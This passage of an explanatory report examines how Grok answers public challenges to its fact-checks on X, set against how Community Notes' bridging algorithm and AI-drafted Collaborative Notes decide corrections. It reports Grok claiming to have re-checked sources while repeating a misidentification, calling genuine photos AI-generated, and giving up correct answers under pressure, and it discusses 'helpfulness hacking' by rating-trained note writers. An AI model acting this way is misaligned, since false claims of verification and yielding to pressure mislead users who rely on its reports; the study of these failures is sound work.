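The United States and Israel began strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and one strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) follows Grok's answers about a video of the aftermath. On 1 March, Grok told one user that the video showed a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. When another user asked for proof, Grok linked to a 2014 NBC News broadcast, but the footage looked nothing like the video. A user pointed this out, and Grok still said that the two were identical, down to a silver car.

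On the same day, Grok told other users that the video showed a 2021 attack in Kabul, and later told some that it did come from Minab. When users accused it of lying, it replied that it was "just updating on verification" and that later news reports had confirmed the location. It also gave inconsistent answers about photographs of graves for the victims, placing them in Jakarta in some replies and giving a different explanation in others, according to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026).

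About a week later, Grok stood by an error despite unusually strong opposition. A genuine video showed rows of fire in the drainage canals along a street in Tehran after Israeli strikes. Grok told users that the video showed the Skirball Fire, a 2017 wildfire in Los Angeles. Users disputed this, added notes to its reply and supplied footage of the 2017 fire for comparison. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, told Grok to "revise your understanding based on the Community Note". Grok answered that it had checked the sources again, including the BBC, Al Jazeera and AP, and that the clip still matched the California fire. It said the Persian street signs were edits. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports no correction.

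This reply shows why a bot's claim to have checked is poor evidence that it re-verified its answer. Grok may have run a search, since it cited real strikes on Tehran's oil facilities. But reports about those strikes could not show where the clip came from. Grok had to compare the clip with the 2017 footage, and it either did not or got the comparison wrong.

On 8 March a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow's Central Station, and an account on X presented a video of it as the result of an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. Grok agreed with the caption. It later changed its answer to a 2024 residential fire in Tel Aviv, which was also wrong. It repeatedly told another user that a real photograph of the fire was AI-generated. By the next day Grok had apologised and acknowledged misidentifying the video, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in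 Tel Aviv* (2026).

### Sorting the disputes

The disputes fall into four types: stubborn errors, justified corrections, unjustified reversals and inconsistencies between threads. Several belong to more than one type.

| Dispute | When Grok first gave a right answer | Did the error return? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Guard photographs | In another thread | Unknown | Inconsistency |
| Fabricated airport video | Sometimes in the same minute as a wrong one | Yes, even after the note | Inconsistency |
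| AP photograph from Gaza | Within about a day | Yes, about 30 hours later | Justified correction that did not last |
| Jammu video | The same day | Unknown | Justified correction |
| AFP photograph from Gaza | Within days | Yes, the next day | Stubborn error, then a correction that did not last |
| Boston footage | After two days | Unknown | Error from a false source, corrected later |
| Bondi Beach rescuer | At the start | Yes, occasionally | Unjustified reversal |
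| Minab school video | Later the same day | Unknown | Stubborn error and inconsistency |
| Tehran street fires | No correction reported | – | Stubborn error |
| Glasgow fire | By the next day | Unknown | Stubborn error, then a justified correction |

Reporters covered most of these cases because Grok had failed, so the table can't show how common each type is. A fifth type, in which Grok keeps a correct answer, is nearly absent because it rarely makes news. Grok did contradict the man who posted the airport video, and many of the debates that Mei and colleagues read presumably ended the same way.

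Even a very reliable bot could produce a list like this. At the rate estimated earlier, Grok has roughly 300,000 debates a week. If a tenth of them concern a wrong answer and Grok corrects 99% of those, about 300 errors would still go uncorrected every week, far more than journalists could write about. The cases show that each type of failure happens, and that Grok can publicly admit an error and still give a wrong answer the next day.

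### What makes a correction last?

Grok corrected its Jammu answer within hours when given a police statement in the thread, but comparison footage did not get it to correct its answer about the Tehran video. Reporters checked Grok's later answers only in the two Gaza cases, and in both the error had returned within about a day, as one would expect if corrections do not carry over from one thread to the next.

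A Community Note under the original post can affect more of Grok's answers than a reply can, because Grok can find the note whenever someone asks about that post. Grok used the note on the airport video within a minute. But it rejected the note on the Tehran video, and in the Boston case it relied on a draft note that contributors had not approved. Grok seems to treat a note as one more source that it may accept or reject.

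News coverage may correct Grok more durably than user objections do, because new articles can change what it finds in every thread. Grok attributed its changed answer about Minab to later reports, and its answers about Boston and Bondi improved as coverage grew. But users were also objecting during the same period, so the timing only suggests that coverage caused the changes. Coverage also did not prevent Grok from returning to its wrong answer about the AP photograph, which newspapers around the world had printed with the correct caption.

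xAI, which operates Grok, could correct an answer everywhere, but none of the reports on the disputes in the table describes xAI doing so. When Information Age asked about the Bondi errors, xAI sent what looked like an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

On 6 August 2025, Grok wrote in a reply to a German user that the campaign organisation Campact got a large share of its funding from the federal government. Campact, which is funded by private donations, went to court. On 23 September, LG Hamburg (2025), a regional court, issued an interim injunction that prohibited xAI from spreading the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Grok's post was still online then, 48 days after it appeared.

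xAI had an opportunity to respond but offered no evidence for the claim. The court held that xAI was responsible for Grok's statements because it had adopted them as its own by presenting them on its account. It rejected the idea that users would discount a claim because an AI had written it, since Grok itself describes its statements as based on facts.

heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that a journalist then asked Grok whether taxes fund Campact, and Grok correctly answered that they do not. Grok attributed its answer to the injunction, but the cause is unclear. xAI may have added a filter or an instruction, or Grok may have found articles about the case. One correct answer does not show that the correction lasted. The injunction was provisional, and the main proceedings were still pending at the time.

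A correct answer months later could also come from a new model. When Full Fact asked Google about errors it had found while testing several chatbots, Google replied that the tests had used outdated Gemini models and that Gemini's website now consistently debunked the same claims. A newer model, better search results and published fact-checks could have contributed to that improvement.

### Why do models yield in experiments while Grok holds firm?

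Part of the answer is that the two kinds of evidence mostly describe different rates. Many of the experiments measure only the loss rate, while most of the disputes on X began with a wrong answer, so they are evidence about the repair rate. A model can do badly on both, as Tran's small model did when a user merely expressed doubt. Someone who saw only how it handled its wrong answers might well have called it stubborn. Grok showed both failures when it gave up the right name in the Bondi case and defended its misidentification of a fire in the Tehran case.

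The subject matter also differs, since the experiments used mostly written questions and nearly all of the disputes on X concern where a photograph or video came from. A person can see that two clips show different fires when they appear side by side. If Grok can't compare clips reliably, the best evidence an objector can offer will do little to correct it. The false article about Crabtree was plain text, which a language model can process easily, so Grok may be more likely to accept a false written claim than evidence from a genuine photograph.

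Grok's response may also depend on whether the model receives its earlier reply. If it doesn't, the bot may analyse the post afresh, find the same misleading resemblance and repeat its mistake. It would then look stubborn even though it had hardly considered the objection. If it does, the invented details in that reply might make the error harder to abandon, as a flawed derivation did in Huang and Zhang's test.

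xAI's instruction of May 2025 to be extremely sceptical may also have made Grok firmer, even against valid corrections. Because xAI has changed both the model and the prompt since then, the disputes of 2025 and 2026 do not all describe the same system.

### Scoring answers before and after a dispute

To find out how Grok usually responds to disputes, researchers would need to take a random sample of them and score its answers before and after each objection for accuracy. The raters should not know which answer came first or what the objector wanted. Researchers would also record whether each objector expressed doubt, proposed another answer or supplied evidence, and whether that evidence was genuine. They could then use the scores to calculate how often Grok replaced a correct answer with a wrong one and how often it corrected a wrong answer.

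About 385 wrong first answers are enough to estimate a repair rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. If one in five disputed answers is wrong, finding that many would require scoring about 1,900 disputes. Mei and colleagues' dataset already includes roughly 5,600 interactions labelled as debates. When a user replies directly to Grok, the dataset contains the first answer, the objection and the second answer.

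Many of those debates have no factual answer to score, and some of the posts have disappeared since the team collected them. Professional fact-checkers also often disagree about political claims. Raters would therefore do better to start with questions that have a definite answer, such as when someone took a photograph.

Individual cases can't show how often Grok's answer changes by chance. To measure this, researchers could ask Grok the original question again in a new thread at about the time of the dispute, without any objection. They could then repeat the question a day, a week and a month later to see whether any correction lasts. AFP's reporting shows that an apparent correction can fail even the one-day check.

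## How do Community Notes decide which corrections to show?

Volunteer contributors decide which Community Notes are shown, whereas Grok itself decides whether readers who dispute its answers in a thread have a point. A note needs support from contributors who usually disagree with each other, so even a large majority may not be enough. This way of ranking notes is called bridging. Twitter, now X, launched Community Notes in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar requirement for notes on Meta's own platforms.

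### From a proposed note to a displayed one

Suppose a contributor sees the post that dates the bridge to 1874. She writes a short note giving the year as 1878, links to the city's archive and marks the post as "potentially misleading". Ordinary readers can't see her note yet, but other contributors can, and they rate it "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful".

According to *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation in different languages, new contributors can only rate notes until they have helped five notes reach a status of Helpful or Not Helpful. After that, they can also write notes. Other users can request a note, and X shows these requests to its most successful writers. Since 2025, AI note writers have also been able to propose notes. Eight of them wrote half of the notes visible in early May 2026, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community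 Notes*.

After a note meets the standard, X waits at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings before showing it, according to X's documentation from March 2025. It can wait up to 180 minutes longer if a statistical model predicts that the note will soon lose its Helpful status. A displayed note can still disappear if later ratings lower its score, but its status usually becomes final after two weeks.

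Outsiders can check this process because X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) used that code to calculate notes' scores independently. Nobody outside xAI can check Grok's decisions to accept or reject a challenge in this way.

### How does the scoring model work?

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model at the centre of the system. It predicts how each contributor will rate each note:

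predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

A rating of Helpful counts as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *μ* | The general tendency of all contributors to rate notes helpful |
| *i*ᵤ | How lenient contributor *u* is compared with others |
| *i*ₙ | The helpfulness score of note *n*, which remains after the other terms have explained what they can |
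| *f*ᵤ | Contributor *u*'s viewpoint, as a position on a line with zero in the middle |
| *f*ₙ | The viewpoint that note *n* appeals to, on the same line |

The product *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ is positive when the contributor and the note are on the same side of zero, and negative when they are on opposite sides. The model estimates all the positions from the ratings, without X asking contributors about their politics. It places contributors close together if they tend to rate the same notes the same way.

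Streaming services and shops use the same kind of equation to recommend films or goods, relying on the product term to predict what a particular person will like. Community Notes uses that term to remove the effect of viewpoint and then judges the note by *i*ₙ alone. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note is rated Helpful if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40 and Not Helpful if it is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings, and X doesn't display them.

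A simplified example shows how this differs from a vote. Suppose *μ* is 0.2, every contributor is equally lenient (*i*ᵤ = 0), and contributors hold one of two viewpoints, +1 or −1. Everyone at +1 rates note A as 1, and everyone at −1 rates it 0. The model has to satisfy two equations:

0.2 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 1

0.2 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0

Adding them gives *i*ₙ = 0.3, and subtracting them gives *f*ₙ = 0.5. Note B has an average rating of 0.8 on both sides, so its *f*ₙ is 0 and its *i*ₙ is 0.6. At a threshold of 0.4, X would display B but not A.

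Now suppose 90% of the raters are at +1. A's average rating rises to 0.9, higher than B's 0.8, but A's two equations stay the same, so its score does too. Birdwatch's original rule would have produced the opposite result, because it required 84% of a note's ratings to be helpful. A would have qualified with 90%, and B would have failed if its average of 0.8 came from 80% of raters on each side finding it helpful.

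In this simplified version, the model averages the two sides' mean ratings, so each side has equal weight regardless of its size, and a note needs a result of at least 0.6. A note can reach that with weak support from one side. For example, if everyone at +1 rates it 1, an average of 0.2 from the people at −1 is enough.

### What if only one side rates a note?

The example leaves out regularisation, a penalty on large values that stops the model from fitting a few ratings too closely. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) gives the penalty weights as 0.15 for terms such as *i*ₙ and 0.03 for the viewpoint terms. Because the penalty on a high helpfulness score is five times the penalty on an equally high viewpoint value, the model attributes support to viewpoint when it can.

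Suppose only contributors at +1 have rated note A, and all of them rated it 1. Any *i*ₙ and *f*ₙ that add up to 0.8 would fit these ratings. The penalty, 0.15*i*ₙ² + 0.03*f*ₙ², is smallest when *i*ₙ is about 0.13 and *f*ₙ about 0.67. If the other terms stay fixed, another thousand ratings from the same side would hardly change these values.

The score is lower than the 0.3 that A received when the other side rejected it. With these values, the model predicts a rating of −0.33 from the absent side, lower than the zeros that side gave in the first example. A group that supports a note therefore cannot get it displayed just by bringing in more like-minded people.

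### What else does X check?

The published equation is the core of a larger system. Andreou and Sirivianos list further conditions, including that *f*ₙ must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so Note A, at exactly 0.5, would also fail this condition. X also runs separate versions of the model for some topics, groups of contributors, and regions where Community Notes arrived later.

Another, more direct check on accuracy uses the reasons raters can give for their ratings, one of which is that the note is incorrect. X raises the threshold for showing a note, or blocks it completely, if this reason is surprisingly common among raters whom the model did not expect to choose it. An "incorrect" from a likely supporter of the note therefore counts for more than one from a habitual opponent. In the bridge thread, the same principle would give extra weight to an objection from someone who normally defends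 Grok.

The core model also runs twice. After the first run, X removes the ratings of contributors who have not shown a pattern of recognising notes that appeal across viewpoints, and scores the notes again. This gives contributors a reason to predict what others will accept. Alimohammadi and others (2026), cited by Andreou and Sirivianos, argue that systems of this kind push raters with minority views towards the majority. Bridging doesn't make individual ratings independent, although it protects a decision against a one-sided majority.

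Despite these additions, the helpfulness score explains most decisions. When Andreou and Sirivianos estimated the scores themselves, a randomly chosen note that X had displayed outscored a randomly chosen note rated Not Helpful 99.3% of the time.

### Do displayed notes reduce the spread of false posts?

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, ran survey experiments that randomly assigned who saw a note with a post. Notes that the algorithm had selected made people less likely to agree with the misleading claim, with effects comparable to those of professional fact-checks. On Twitter itself, people who saw the notes were significantly less likely to reshare the posts.

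Later studies support this finding. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), cited by Wack and Warren, found that notes reduced likes and other engagement with false posts and limited how far the posts spread. A 2026 study by Chuai and others, cited by Andreou and Sirivianos, found a similar effect on resharing.

A note can only affect people who see the post after the note appears. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note, while most views and engagement came in the first few hours. According to a submission published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, criticism of this delay led X to announce a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025.

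### How often do notes appear on posts that users put to Grok?

Two research teams matched public Community Notes data to posts that users had asked Grok about. Bobek and colleagues examined 69,157 such posts from spring 2025. Users had requested a note on 11.2% of them, but contributors had written notes on only 4.9%. Of the 8,018 notes on these posts, 18.8% were rated helpful.

Many of those posts were jokes or general questions that needed no correction. The comparison in the table uses only posts that users asked Grok to verify. Wack and Warren's figures come from January and February 2026.

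| | Bobek and colleagues, 2025 | Wack and Warren, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with any note | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Posts with a displayed note | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Grok's median response time | 2.68 minutes | 59 seconds |
| Median time to the first displayed note | 21 hours after the post | 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok |

The two response times and the two note delays in the table are not strictly comparable. Bobek and colleagues measured Grok's speed across all kinds of request, and their 21-hour note delay also covers posts that users did not ask Grok to verify. The two note delays also start at different moments, which matters because users typically take hours to ask Grok about a post. The 7.3-hour delay therefore doesn't prove that notes have become faster.

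Users usually ask Grok about a post before a Community Note appears on it. For 85.7% of the posts in the 2025 data that eventually received a helpful note, users had called on Grok before the note was visible. In early 2026, the note appeared before the first question to Grok on only 5.7% of the posts with displayed notes.

In the 2026 data, contributors wrote the first note a median of half an hour after the first question to Grok, and 45.5% of first notes came before that question. Much of the delay before a note appears therefore arises while it collects ratings, or because its score never reaches the threshold and contributors have to write another.

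Bobek and colleagues found no significant association between the number of times users asked Grok about a post and the post's chance of receiving a helpful note. Contributors do not seem to treat many users asking "Is this true?" as a sign that a post needs attention.

Language also limits which corrections appear, because a note needs enough raters who can read it. Just over half of the requests to Grok in spring 2025 were in languages other than English. Andreou and Sirivianos found only 1,921 notes in Greek script among 2.3 million. X had displayed 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% of all notes. After the researchers adjusted for the smaller number of ratings that Greek notes receive, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%, so the shortage of raters explains the gap.

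### Do the posts need a correction?

Wack and Warren's main analysis covers the 29,294 questioned posts that were still online and were not replies. Contributors had written notes on 15.6% of these posts, and 3.3% carried a displayed note. This low coverage matters because many of the posts may be inaccurate. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of them and judged 51.4% of those true.

If Grok's verdicts are roughly right, about half of the posts may therefore have needed no correction. Contributors concentrated on the other half. The table shows what happens to notes that call a post misleading, from when they are written to when they are displayed.

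| Grok's verdict on the post | Posts with such a note | Share of those where one was displayed | Displayed notes as a share of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 25.4% | 27.5% | 7.0% |
| True | 10.0% | 15.5% | 1.6% |

Posts that Grok judged false were more than four times as likely to carry a displayed note as posts it judged true. This is partly because contributors wrote fewer notes on the posts Grok judged true, and partly because raters were more divided about those notes. Yet 93% of the posts Grok judged false had no displayed note, even though contributors had at least seven months to write one in the period X's data covers.

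Displayed notes covered 3.3% of the posts when Wack and Warren counted every post equally, and 5.3% when they weighted each post by its likes. Contributors thus reach popular posts more often, but most of what people doubt still has no displayed note.

Grok and the volunteers sometimes contradict each other. X displayed 171 notes on 152 posts that Grok had judged true. According to an AI model's classification, the volunteers called the post's central claim false in 57.3% of these notes. In another 37.4%, they did not dispute the central claim but objected to its framing, added context, corrected a detail or pointed out that the facts had since changed. Readers of posts in the first group face two incompatible judgments, and the data do not show which is right.

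### Why can't a note confirm that a post is true?

Contributors can mark a post as "not misleading" and explain why in a note that other contributors can rate, but X will never show that note to ordinary readers. Wack and Warren examined the August 2026 version of the scoring code and found two rules that give notes Helpful status, both of which apply only to notes that call a post misleading.

The rule dates from the system's early days. In March 2022, Twitter stopped assigning statuses to confirming notes because raters often answered that the post did not need a note. It resumed later that year, but confirming notes could not receive Helpful status. X's documentation includes a plan to change this.

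Contributors still wrote 2,981 confirming notes on the questioned posts, more than a quarter of all notes on those posts. Raters marked these notes Helpful in 60.6% of ratings, compared with 50.0% for notes calling a post misleading. These percentages are raw shares, not bridging scores, so they don't show how many of the notes would pass the threshold.

Professional fact-checkers also concentrate on false claims. In a collection of about 118,000 fact-checks from 39 organisations, only 8% of verdicts were "true". Grok confirms claims more often because users choose what it checks.

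The rule matters for public challenges because an objection can be wrong. Suppose Grok correctly dates the bridge to 1878 and 50 users insist on 1874. If a contributor writes a note under Grok's answer confirming the date, it won't be shown, no matter how many people on both sides would rate it helpful. She could instead write a note under one of the objections, but a note on a reply is extremely unlikely to appear, and it would leave the other 49 uncorrected.

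### Can notes correct Grok's own replies?

Users in Wack and Warren's sample asked Grok about 5,384 posts that were replies to other posts. Only one of these replies (about 0.02%) had a displayed note, compared with 3.3% of the top-level posts. This estimate rests on a single case, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.1%.

Grok's answers are also replies, and it posted about 2.2 million a week in the autumn of 2025. At a rate of one in 5,384, about 400 of them would carry a note each week. The real number is probably lower, because users had chosen the replies in the sample as worth checking, whereas most of Grok's replies go undisputed.

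This result is unsurprising because notes need ratings to be shown. In the Birdwatch pilot, a note needed at least five ratings to get any status, and bridging requires those ratings to come from more than one side. Few people see a typical Grok reply, and most of those who do are presumably not contributors looking for notes to rate.

Even among top-level posts, popular ones are much more likely to carry a displayed note. Wack and Warren divided the questioned posts into five equal groups by number of likes. Notes were displayed on 0.1% of posts in the least popular group, which had a median of 161 likes, and on 6.2% in the most popular group, which had a median of 36,039. Most of Grok's replies get no likes.

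Notes sometimes appear on Grok's replies when an error attracts unusual attention, as in the Bondi Beach and Tehran cases. Researchers could count all of these notes, because X publishes the identifier of every post with a note and Grok's replies all come from one account.

A note under the post that Grok was asked about reaches more people than one under Grok's reply, and Grok may cite it in later answers, as it did with the fabricated airport video. But this only works if the original post is misleading. Gavin Newsom's photographs of sleeping troops were genuine, so a note confirming them could not have appeared under his post. Contributors would have had to add notes to each of Grok's wrong replies and to the posts of people who had repeated them.

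### How do the two mechanisms compare?

| | Challenge to the bot | Community Note |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any user who can reply in the thread | A contributor who proposes a note, sometimes after requests from users |
| Who decides | The model, under instructions from the operator | Contributors with different viewpoints, through a published formula |
| Speed | Usually a minute or a few minutes | Usually hours, with a minimum wait of 30 minutes |
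| Coverage | Most requests get some answer | 3.3% of questioned top-level posts and almost no replies |
| Visibility | A further reply in the thread, with few views | Directly under the post, wherever X shows it |
| Permanence | The reply remains, but later answers may repeat the error | Ratings can remove the note, usually only in the first two weeks |
| Resistance to majorities | No formal protection, and models often follow majorities in experiments | High if the majority comes from one side of the main political divide |

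Notes are only partly protected against majorities. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a displayed note that lost its Helpful status about a day after the owner of a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote it down.

### Does bridging withhold true corrections?

Note A in the worked example failed because one side disliked it, which could have happened even if the note was accurate. Critics of Community Notes object that a system built on agreement will fail to correct the very false claims that one political camp is determined to believe.

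There is good evidence that divisive subjects receive fewer notes. For several topics, Andreou and Sirivianos calculated the share of notes that X displayed.

| Topic | Share of notes displayed |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

These shares do not measure how many accurate notes X withheld, because contributors may also write worse notes on subjects they feel strongly about. The researchers found that contributors tend to write notes that favour their own side. ISD's report supports the objection more directly, since it found that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished.

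Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed 1.9 million notes and compared the model's viewpoint line with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries. The line broadly matched the left-right divide. They concluded that the system corrects polarising content too rarely, including around elections, when a missing correction may do the most harm.

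Notes can also stay hidden when raters disagree about something other than politics. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second division among raters, which they interpret as trust or distrust of institutions such as health agencies and mainstream media. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and caused little political division, X displayed 71.5% of those that also caused little division on institutional trust, but 11.7% of those that caused the most.

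A model with two viewpoint lines would not automatically get these notes shown, because their helpfulness scores were low in that version too. Some of the withheld notes may simply be less helpful. X would also have to decide whether to require agreement across both divisions, which would be stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which would let more notes through.

Defenders of bridging accept that it misses good notes. *Birdwatch*, quoted in *Community Notes by X*, explains that the designers value precision over recall, meaning they would rather leave out some accurate notes than display inaccurate ones. This priority is reasonable for a correction that X attaches to somebody else's post, often in front of a large audience. Research cited in *Community Notes* also suggests that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate, at least on some subjects.

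The priority still has a drawback, since readers may take the absence of a note as a sign that a post is fine. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment by Pennycook and others (2020) in which warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate. X does not show ordinary readers whether a post lacks a note because nobody objected or because raters could not agree.

*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) defends bridging on different grounds, arguing that it favours corrections that appeal to the people most inclined to believe a false claim. A note that only its author's allies find helpful may persuade few people, since those readers probably doubted the claim already. The paper also argues that leaving the choice to users has an advantage, because governments and companies may prefer corrections that suit their own interests.

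This defence is stronger when contributors object to a note's wording than when they object to its facts. If they reject an accurate note because it sounds hostile, a calmer version may win them over, and the rule will have improved the correction. But rewriting will not help if they refuse to accept the fact itself, and undecided readers who might have learned something from the note will never see it.

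The objection applies to some of Grok's most serious documented errors. Grok repeatedly misattributed genuine photographs of starving children in Gaza to other countries and years, and notes about Israel and Gaza had the lowest display rate of the ten topics that Andreou and Sirivianos measured. A note could establish where a picture was taken by giving the photographer's name, the date and a link to the agency's archive, but it would still need ratings from people who disagree about the war before it could be displayed.

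## Does crowd feedback improve corrections that an AI has drafted?

Since February 2026, X has run a version of Community Notes, called Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to contributors' objections. This is the closest real test of whether an AI's text improves when a crowd disputes it. Grok decides which objections to accept, much as it does in a public thread, but contributors' ratings determine whether readers see the note.

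### Can an AI write the notes if people still rate them?

Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that people and AI models should both write notes, but only people should rate them. They argue that readers trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, not who writes them. They expected models to be good at quickly combining widely available information, and people to be better at breaking news and niche subjects. Three of the nine authors worked on Community Notes at X, and members of the group later wrote much of the research on how the system performs.

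The proposal also lists risks. A model that learns to earn good ratings might write persuasive notes that are wrong, which the paper calls "helpfulness hacking". Human writers might lose interest, notes might converge on one bland style, and volunteers might have more notes than they can rate.

Developers could also use the ratings to train the writing model. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards answers that people prefer and is one suspected cause of sycophancy. Li and colleagues propose reinforcement learning from community feedback instead. Developers would first train a reward model to predict how different types of contributor would rate a note. When the writing model drafts a note, the reward model simulates those ratings, and the system uses them to calculate the note's probable helpfulness score. Training then favors drafts with high predicted scores.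 Real contributors rate the new notes, and their ratings provide more training data.

Suppose nine in ten raters share one viewpoint. They give draft A an average rating of 0.95, while the other raters give it 0.35. Both groups give draft B an average of 0.70. Training on the overall average would favour A, which scores 0.89. If both viewpoints count equally, as in the simplified version of bridging, B scores higher, at 0.70 to A's 0.65. The model would then learn to satisfy both groups rather than just the larger one, but a false statement that both liked would still earn a high reward.

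Li and colleagues warn that a model trained only on the predicted score would soon settle on a safe formula. They suggest also rewarding notes that use a new style or follow a new line of research.

### How do AI note writers earn the right to submit notes?

X announced its programme for AI note writers in July 2025 and admitted the first writer on 2 September. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, explain its rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026).

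A new AI note writer must pass automated checks on 50 notes before contributors see any of its work. At least 95% of the notes need working links, and a classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment or abuse. Another model predicts whether contributors would think a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion.

After that, ratings determine how many notes the AI can write. X subtracts the number of the AI's notes rated Not Helpful from the number rated Helpful, then divides by the number the AI submitted in a recent period. A result of 10% allows up to 50 notes a day, and 20% allows up to 500. Raters can therefore limit an AI note writer's output even if it never reads their objections.

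Users who question posts in public threads now also influence which posts AI note writers see. X lists candidate posts using formal requests for notes and other signals, including users asking "@grok is this true?" Bobek and colleagues found no sign of such an influence in the spring of 2025, before AI note writers existed.

### When does an objection change the draft?

X launched Collaborative Notes on 5 February 2026. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), only contributors with "top writer" status could start one, by requesting a note on a post. After a request, Grok reads the post, its comments, any images or video, and existing notes, then checks sources and writes a draft. Automatic filters reject drafts that are not in English, look like spam or have a low estimated accuracy.

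After the AI drafts a note, contributors rate it and can suggest changes in their own words (De, Slaughter and colleagues, *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026). Only people with some record of writing helpful notes can make suggestions (Roboin, *X begins testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes Community Notes*, 2026).

Before revising a note in response to suggestions, the system checks whether the underlying story has changed, whether any suggestions should be adopted, and whether the new text would differ meaningfully from the old. It replaces a draft rated Not Helpful fairly readily, but needs a very strong reason to change one rated Helpful, unless the note turns out to be inaccurate. If the note changes, contributors can see whether Grok adopted their suggestion and why. Each new version gets its own identifier and ratings, and the note's status locks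 after two weeks without changes.

The public bot's prompt from May 2025 has no comparable rule.

### Which suggestions does Grok adopt?

De and colleagues collected every Collaborative Note up to 5 May 2026, a total of 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Only about one in 20 pieces of feedback was a written suggestion. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to classify the suggestions by purpose, and its labels agreed well with those of two human annotators.

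| Purpose of the suggestion | Share of suggestions | Associated change in helpfulness score when adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute a claim in the note | 40.1% | +0.085 |
| Say whether the note is needed or follows policy | 21.4% | +0.086 |
| Add or request context | 15.7% | No significant change |
| Criticise the sources | 7.3% | No significant change |
| Express a value judgement | 6.7% | Not estimated |
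| Object to AI-written notes | 4.8% | Not estimated |
| Improve wording or layout | 4.1% | +0.081 |

Grok adopted, at least in part, 37.7% of the source critiques and 31.3% of the suggestions about wording or layout, compared with 4% of the objections to AI-written notes and 1.2% of the value judgements. It also adopted suggestions more often when they were specific or had checkable details. Nearly half of all suggestions (48.8%) contained nothing verifiable.

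This selectivity is encouraging, because a model that gave in to any objection would presumably have tried to satisfy the moral complaints too. But Grok may simply have adopted the requests that were easiest to carry out. "Use a better source" is easier to act on than "this note is shameful" because it specifies what to change. De and colleagues did not check whether the corrections Grok adopted were true, so a false correction with a convincing source would count as a success.

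The adoption rates depend on another AI judgement. The team used a Grok model, following X's own instructions, to compare two versions of a note and decide whether the new one reflected a suggestion. They report no human check of those decisions.

### Do revised notes get better ratings?

The last version of a Collaborative Note scored significantly higher on average than the first draft. The highest-scoring version did too, but this is weaker evidence because the highest of several noisy scores will usually exceed the first even if the text has not improved. Notes with seven or more versions gained more than notes with two or three, although scores often fell between versions.

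De and colleagues ran regressions on pairs of consecutive versions to find out which suggestions helped. They included a pair only if Grok had adopted at least one suggestion and both versions had a helpfulness score. This left 285 of roughly 8,500 revisions.

When an adopted suggestion had disputed a claim in the draft, the score rose by 0.085 more than it otherwise would have, which would be enough to take a draft from 0.32 to just over the usual display threshold of 0.40. Revisions that drew on suggestions from unusually active raters gained 0.037 more, while those that drew on ideologically extreme raters gained 0.034 less. Evidence seems to help a suggestion get adopted, but links and specific instructions made no significant difference to the revised note's score.

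These associations do not prove that the suggestions caused the gains. Drafts that started 0.10 lower gained about 0.067 more in the next revision. Poor drafts have more room to improve, but some had probably received unusually harsh ratings, and their scores would have risen even without revision. De and colleagues controlled for the starting score, but they had no comparison group of unchanged drafts that new contributors rated again. X could create such a group by randomly delaying some revisions.

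The raters also changed between versions. Among posts with at least two versions, 40.9% of the people who rated the first version also rated the second, and 21.7% rated the fifth. A later version's higher score may therefore partly reflect different raters, although the scoring model adjusts for raters' leniency and viewpoint.

The people who rated Collaborative Notes were also unrepresentative of X users. They had made an average of 936 ratings, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes, and 83.3% had earned the right to write notes. Their viewpoints were more polarised. The results come from experienced volunteers, and users who argue with Grok in a thread may give less useful feedback.

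A note with a higher helpfulness score is not necessarily more accurate. Raters may prefer a revision because Grok corrected an error, wrote more clearly, or removed a true statement that annoyed them. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and others, which found that 97% of the Community Notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Those notes predate AI note writers, and the link between ratings and accuracy could weaken as models learn to get good ratings.

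### Why do so few Collaborative Notes appear?

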